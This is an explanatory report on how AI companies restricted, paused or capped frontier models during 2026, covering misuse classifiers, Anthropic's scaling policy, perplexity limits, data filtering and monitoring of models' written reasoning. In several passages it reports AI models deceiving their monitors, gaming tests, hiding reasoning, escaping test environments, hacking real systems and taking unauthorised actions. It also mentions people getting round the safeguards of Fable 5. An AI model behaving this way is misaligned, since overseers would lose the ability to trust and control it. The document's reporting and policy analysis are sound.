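The exploit results matter more for the decision to restrict Mythos, because an attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often repair a flaw without one. Epoch concluded that the abilities were not just hype. It also concluded that, if access were wide, organisations would have to repair their software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, which supports giving defenders a head start.

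It also suggests that a head start could last about seven months, since a model on the earlier trend would have reached Mythos's level in November rather than April. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploits. By then Anthropic had been selling a model of the same class to the public for four months.

### Filtering the requests: Claude Fable 5

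That model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. On the same day it launched Mythos 5, which Epoch rates as modestly better at hacking than the version Anthropic had withheld in April. Anthropic had built filters that it trusted enough to let anyone use Fable 5, rather than waiting for a less dangerous kind of model. With these filters, the limit now depended mainly on what people asked for and much less on who they were.

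The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, they cover hacking, biological research, distillation and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The hacking and biology filters protect the public from misuse, while the distillation filter mostly protects Anthropic from rivals, though it can also prevent someone from making a copy of the model without the safeguards.

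Classifiers miss some malicious requests and flag some harmless ones. When attacks are rare, most flagged requests can be harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so over 99% of flagged requests would be harmless. A less sensitive classifier would flag fewer harmless requests but miss more malicious ones.

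Anthropic responded by sending some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Harmless users still get an answer, and attackers get only the help a less capable model can give. But Anthropic did this quietly, and two days after the release Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company was changing course after criticism. Users who don't know that a weaker model answered them may blame their own question or wrongly conclude that the stronger model can't do the task.

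Strict filters also have a commercial cost. Amodei said that Anthropic's biological safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that competitors sometimes used them as a selling point against the company. He also said that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Filters can fail too. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, in Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, describes the cautious roll-out of Mythos as justified but notes that people apparently got round Fable's safeguards shortly after its release.

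Anthropic sells its Fable models to the public but limits its Mythos models to vetted organisations. It kept this limit when it released updated versions of both, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### The pause of November 2026

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had found the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He called the resulting delays costly.

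During the pause, Anthropic is withholding new models from general release, and customers keep access to those already on sale. The company could still give a new model to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos. The pause has no end date. Anthropic set the standard its classifiers must meet and will itself judge when they meet it.

Some news reports confused the release pause with a separate measure, the six-week delay in pretraining the company's next model. The January date in those reports applies to the pretraining delay, and the release pause could end before or after it.

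Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise doesn't show that the pause cost the company nothing. Nolan also reports rumours from the weekend before that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed and some experts doubted. Investors may have cared more about signs that Anthropic had powerful models in reserve than about when it would sell them.

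### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also keep a model entirely for its own staff, sometimes for reasons other than caution. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", an unreleased model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks it carried out by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

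An unreleased model may be dangerous, unfinished or an experiment, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Anthropic itself was less sure than before about what Model 2 could do, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models.

By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to adopt a policy of keeping the strongest models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models could do and what people could control. According to the newspaper Yeni Şafak's account of Mills's report, employees were also debating whether to train new models at all. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

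One of their concerns was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. A model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, for example by getting round a restriction. Their other concern was that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning and gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Classifiers like Fable's offer little protection against either problem, since they look for customers with bad intentions.

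Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of internal test environments the previous summer, and that some hacked into real systems, which supports Anthropic's point. An unreleased model can cause harm if it can run commands on a computer connected to the outside world, and it can also help to build its successor.

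The reply is also convenient for a company that earns money by releasing models. It could equally support limiting internal use, and Anthropic has applied it that way at least once. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and restricted its use while it kept testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a middle option in which selected companies and scientists get limited access to the most advanced models, while the public is not offered their full abilities. This resembles Project Glasswing, but Glasswing's members help by repairing software, whereas outside mathematicians or engineers would mainly gain the use of a stronger model. Their access would not help prevent the model from deceiving its developers.

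Well before this debate became public, some researchers expected companies to keep certain models to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six gave more qualified answers, and some thought it would depend on the company.

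Most of the reasons participants gave for expecting secrecy had little to do with safety. In 12 interviews, participants said that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in ten they said that companies would rather use their limited computing power for their own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Participants mentioned the danger of the abilities spreading in only six interviews, and part of that worry was about rivals copying the model.

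Participants who expected public release mostly gave financial reasons. A start-up founder argued that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to show investors that their revenue is growing. Seven participants thought governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through their own contacts or other participants' recommendations, so the proportions may not match opinion in the wider field. Both predictions have since partly come true. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in its systems. The company sells Claude models to anyone, but its staff were also relying on Model 2, which it had no plans to sell.

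One participant had predicted a mixture of the two. Companies would train a very strong model and keep it private, partly because rivals could copy it and partly because it would cost too much to run for customers. They would then use its answers to train cheaper models to sell. Customers would benefit from the hidden model's abilities, but neither they nor outside testers could examine it.

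## When do companies delay, cap or weaken a model before it is built?

Staged release, vetted access and filters limit what people can do with a finished model. Before a model exists, a company can postpone training, promise not to train beyond a certain level of ability, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Most large AI companies promise in their safety policies to base such decisions on what their models can do, but most of the delays they announced in 2026 did not come about this way.

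### How a capability threshold works

A company sets a capability threshold by identifying a severe harm its models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describing how capable a model would have to be to make that harm much more likely. It then tests its models for that capability and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the companies set thresholds, most often for biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research.

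OpenAI sets two levels for each danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so only the Critical level can hold up training.

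In December 2025, METR counted nine companies that set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight that set conditions for halting its development. At the time, Anthropic's policy still implied that it would pause. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

Companies can't let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they rely on indirect tests. Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Even a high score doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, and the tests may underestimate a model if testers fail to bring out everything it can do.

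### Anthropic's promise to pause

In Anthropic's early years, some people who dealt with the company believed it had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him that impression. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, said he took the same message from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Claude 2 fitted that account, since it was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But Anthropic never published such a promise, and some employees have since described not advancing the frontier as the company's working priority at the time.

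In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the company policies that METR compares. It defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. The company has revised the policy repeatedly, and these are the main changes.

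| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A wider exception for careless competitors, and less frequent full assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for models that help states develop weapons |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
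| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause, but regular public reports on risk |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A revised threshold for the automation of AI research |

Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because its tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had since set thresholds for level 4. But it had dropped the "warning sign" tests it had also promised, and the main list of changes on its website did not mention this.

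Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. First, the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that no one could yet reliably protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

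### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company no longer promises to pause alone. The total risk depends on every company that builds frontier models. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful of them set the pace, and the company that stopped loses the leading position it needs for safety research and influence over policy. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

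The argument depends on how much a company would lose by pausing, and on whether its rivals would carry on regardless. Any frontier developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but point out that a pause would show that the company took the risk seriously, and might push others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, with a justification for carrying on, would attract much less attention.

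In its 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. The promises cover only a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic used to justify the change and considers likely enough to prepare for. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

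Anthropic's first policy already had an exception to its promise to pause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, but they report that many people had taken the promise as binding and now trust the company less. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

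They came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason not to declare one. The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

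The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. An outside expert must review the report only if the trust asks, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

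### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of doubling, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double that rate, two years of progress happen in one, and the effective scale grows 81-fold.

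In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic had given METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to the newsletter thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

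Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The first case is clearly some way off. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported that, by the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work from August and took part in more than 90%. The dispute is therefore about the second case, where a rate of 1.3 would be well below the threshold and a rate of 3 far above it.

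Crossing this threshold would bring the promises about competitors into force and require outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. It would not by itself require Anthropic to stop training.

### Delays in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for evidence that they behaved well.

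Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where models are trained. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

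On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. The company wants the time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than a year.

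Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, during the delay, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Before it adds an important new algorithm to training, it now assesses whether the result will be safe and whether people will be able to monitor it.

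Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI. The company has published no test for deciding whether its progress is sufficient, and outsiders can't easily check the dates either. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong.

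Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the same model, Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research has a much larger effect, if the company keeps it up.

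These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only time. If the new computing clusters prevent someone from stealing the next model's weights, the delay will have been useful even if it gains no time. Lifland doesn't think measures of this size are enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

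### A shared limit based on perplexity

Anthropic decided on its own how long to delay, and competitors didn't have to match the delay. On 22 November 2026, eight days before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a limit that all frontier developers could share. He wanted to base it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1, which has a natural logarithm of about −2.3. Dividing by the three tokens and dropping the minus sign gives an average of about 0.77, called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to that power, which here is about 2.15.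 On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

Pachocki published values for OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code that was kept out of their training. He didn't give the base of the logarithm, so the perplexities below assume the natural logarithm, as is usual in the field.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
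|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

He argued that particular tests go out of date, since GPT-4 had already come close to full marks on the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while perplexity has stayed informative. He also expected AI to speed up pretraining research. After the sudden run of mathematical results at about 0.76, he thought a similar burst of pretraining discoveries was conceivable as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

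OpenAI therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other indicators, and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. A company could apply such a limit early because it can measure perplexity during pretraining, whereas most capability tests need a model that has also been through post-training.

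Pachocki admitted that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason in steps. And nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, because some of the text is unpredictable. Near that value, small drops in perplexity would mean larger gains in ability, so equal drops would not mean equal increases in danger.

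The third weakness is the most serious for a limit, because a company could respect a perplexity limit and still make its models much more able. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although almost three years separate them, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. He also doubts that falling perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, because many other things improved at the same time. He mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

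Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second looks much worse. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would remove this difference. Microsoft also ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own data, with the same tokens, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore compare scores directly if one of them shares its test data.

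Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, and noted that the company preferred tests of capability but had not named a specific one. In early December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power to recent gains in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A limit of 10^26 operations per model would have allowed all of these, whereas a perplexity limit would reflect gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing power, as long as those gains came in pretraining.

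Kaplan still described computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Lifland prefers a cap on all the computing power a company uses for research to capability thresholds. Such a cap could therefore slow progress even where a cap on a single training run would not. Anthropic already measures part of this total. In one week of July 2026, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae.

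### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A company can also train a model on schedule but keep it from learning about a dangerous subject, such as how to make biological weapons, by removing material on that subject from the data before pretraining. Companies usually train on everything and then teach the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can undo the refusals with a little further training. OpenAI removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from the data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

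O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the method that same month in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the training data for some. A list of suspicious terms picked out documents, and a classifier then judged them. The filtered models lacked knowledge relevant to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

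The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back into the models, as an attacker with the weights might. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps least when a model can look things up, as most commercial models now can.

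A later experiment by Rathi and Radford, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced the models' medical ability just as much and harmed their other abilities less. Token filtering also worked better on larger models. For the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. This trend matters because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were tiny by the standards of frontier companies, though Rathi and Radford's were also much smaller than frontier models.

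Filtering suits subjects that make up a small, recognisable part of the data. It would be much harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to exploit a flaw in a program as to write and repair software. A company must also decide what to remove before training starts. If a classifier blocks too much, the company can adjust it the next day, but it may have to retrain the model to restore what a data filter removed. It also has no unfiltered version to offer vetted vaccine researchers unless it trains a second model.

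## Which lines of research do companies restrict?

A company can also restrict the research itself by telling its staff, or customers who use its models, what they may not study or build. It may restrict work it considers dangerous, such as using a new model to design a stronger one, or work that could hurt the company, such as a study that finds fault with its products. One restriction can have several motives, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of which mattered most.

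### Anthropic's 14-day wait

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, the successor builds the next, and no person takes part or understands the process. Lifland quotes Amodei as writing that AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Amodei adds that Anthropic has for years used models for routine jobs, such as writing code to filter training data. He wants a rule that draws a line somewhere between these two uses.

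Anthropic announced its own restriction on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. In a summary of the announcement published in *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that work on safety and security can start at once. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

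The wait Amodei wants legislators to impose would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. It would bind every company at or near the frontier but exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic presents its own shorter wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

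Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

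The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. But the waits add up over successive models, so in Gould and Bostock's results each day of waiting gains about 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. They compare this with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that pacing might gain a year or two. At the 2.1 ratio, gaining one year would take a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, because the ratio falls as the wait grows.

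The length of the wait probably matters because new models can come out only weeks apart. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, but at that pace capabilities researchers would lack the newest model less than a third of the time with a 14-day wait, and would usually be one model behind with a 60-day wait.

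The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even this gives the company too much credit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of full self-improvement and the point where people lose control. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and only if all research stopped during them. He objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position relies on the collective-action argument that Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause alone, and it has the same weakness.

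### Where safety work ends and capabilities work begins

The exemption for safety work is the hardest part of the rule to apply. Suppose that during a wait, a researcher asks the new model to investigate why an older one deletes failing software tests instead of fixing the code. This is safety work, because a model that cheats on tests may also deceive the people who supervise it. But correcting this behavior would also make the older model a better programmer, and Anthropic would presumably train later models the same way.

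Even the routine jobs Amodei mentions can help make models safer or more capable. Code that filters training data can remove material about weapons, but it can also remove badly written text, which makes the next model more capable. Code that speeds up calculations on chips frees computing power for every kind of research, including safety research.

Anthropic's wording refers to work "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the restriction depends on the researcher's purpose. This lets safety teams continue their work, but researchers can describe the purpose of almost any project in terms of safety. A test based on effects would be harder to evade, but it would also stop much of the work the exemption is meant to protect, including anything like reinforcement learning from human feedback.

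If a project might count as either, the company can apply the wait and delay it by two weeks at most. With a wait of 90 days or more, the same caution could hold up urgent safety work, so a rule with a longer wait needs a more exact definition.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line for itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it, but the company hasn't promised a log of which jobs used the new model during the 14 days. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Lifland's projection above for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but a company that exempted minor upgrades could keep improving its research tools in small steps. Read literally, a rule that starts "after training" also doesn't cover the use of unfinished versions during training.

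### OpenAI and recurrent depth

Anthropic's wait restricts what a finished model may work on. OpenAI says it has restricted part of a model's design so that people can keep reading the model's reasoning.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why AI models write out their reasoning. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, probably around 100 in a modern frontier model, and then produces a word. Hard problems need more steps than one pass allows. Since 2024, models have handled them by writing intermediate results as text, called a chain of thought, and reading it back in for another pass. Companies adopted the method to make models more capable, but it also let people, or other AI systems, check the text for bad intentions.

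Writing everything down is also slow. Between layers, the model works with lists of thousands of numbers, which can hold much more than a word, but it has to reduce them to words at the end of each pass. With recurrent depth, the model sends its intermediate result through some of the same layers again before it writes anything, which adds steps of computation without adding weights. But the extra steps leave no text, and researchers can't yet reliably interpret the numbers.

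In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in GPT-6 Astra, which was about to come out. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers complained that the report had caused undue alarm. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), they said they had limited the technique's use so that the model's reasoning stayed legible.

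According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice that of GPT-4. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another between input and output. If GPT-4 had 100 such steps, Astra would have fewer than 200. A reader of Astra's chain of thought would then see at least one word for every 200 steps, compared with one for every 100 in GPT-4. The reader would lose some detail, but long reasoning would still have to pass through text many times. Outsiders can't calculate the actual number of steps, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's design.

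Critics worried mainly about what might follow Astra. Several safety experts told Kahn that OpenAI would normalize the technique and that other companies would take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

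The limit on recurrent depth has not been enough to keep monitoring as good as it was. OpenAI acknowledged that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. A security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* said Astra hid its reasoning in most tested cases, and that some successful attacks left no trace in that reasoning. Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and expected it to get harder, though for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. If he is right, even a model without recurrence could become difficult to read. OpenAI planned extra monitoring for Astra.

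At the launch, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling" until it had regained enough confidence, but he didn't specify the level. The promise would mean more if it included a number, such as the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that monitors must catch. Without one, OpenAI can decide after each decline in monitoring that it has not yet reached the limit.

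Unlike many restrictions in this field, limiting recurrent depth costs the company money. Recurrent depth makes models cheaper to run, and customers were complaining about prices, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use as much of it as possible. The Mint column argues that OpenAI had already used too much for that reason, with a stock market listing ahead. Competitors have the same incentive and have made no binding promise to limit their use.

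### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and that June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They included four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
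- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on other things, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The wording left Google a lot of room for interpretation. A system that sorts drone footage does not have injury as its main purpose, even if a commander uses the results to choose targets. "Internationally accepted norms" for surveillance are also hard to identify, since governments disagree about them. Still, the list was public, and an employee who thought a project broke it could quote it to a manager.

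In February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out any application in advance.

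Hassabis and Manyika justified Google's change of position on military work by citing competition. They did not argue that AI weapons had become safer since 2018. The pledge listed what Google would not build, but it included no conditions for lifting those limits, such as a change in competition.

### Research that could hurt the company

When DeepMind delays a paper for competitive reasons, it keeps a method from its rivals. Some restrictions instead keep a conclusion from the public.

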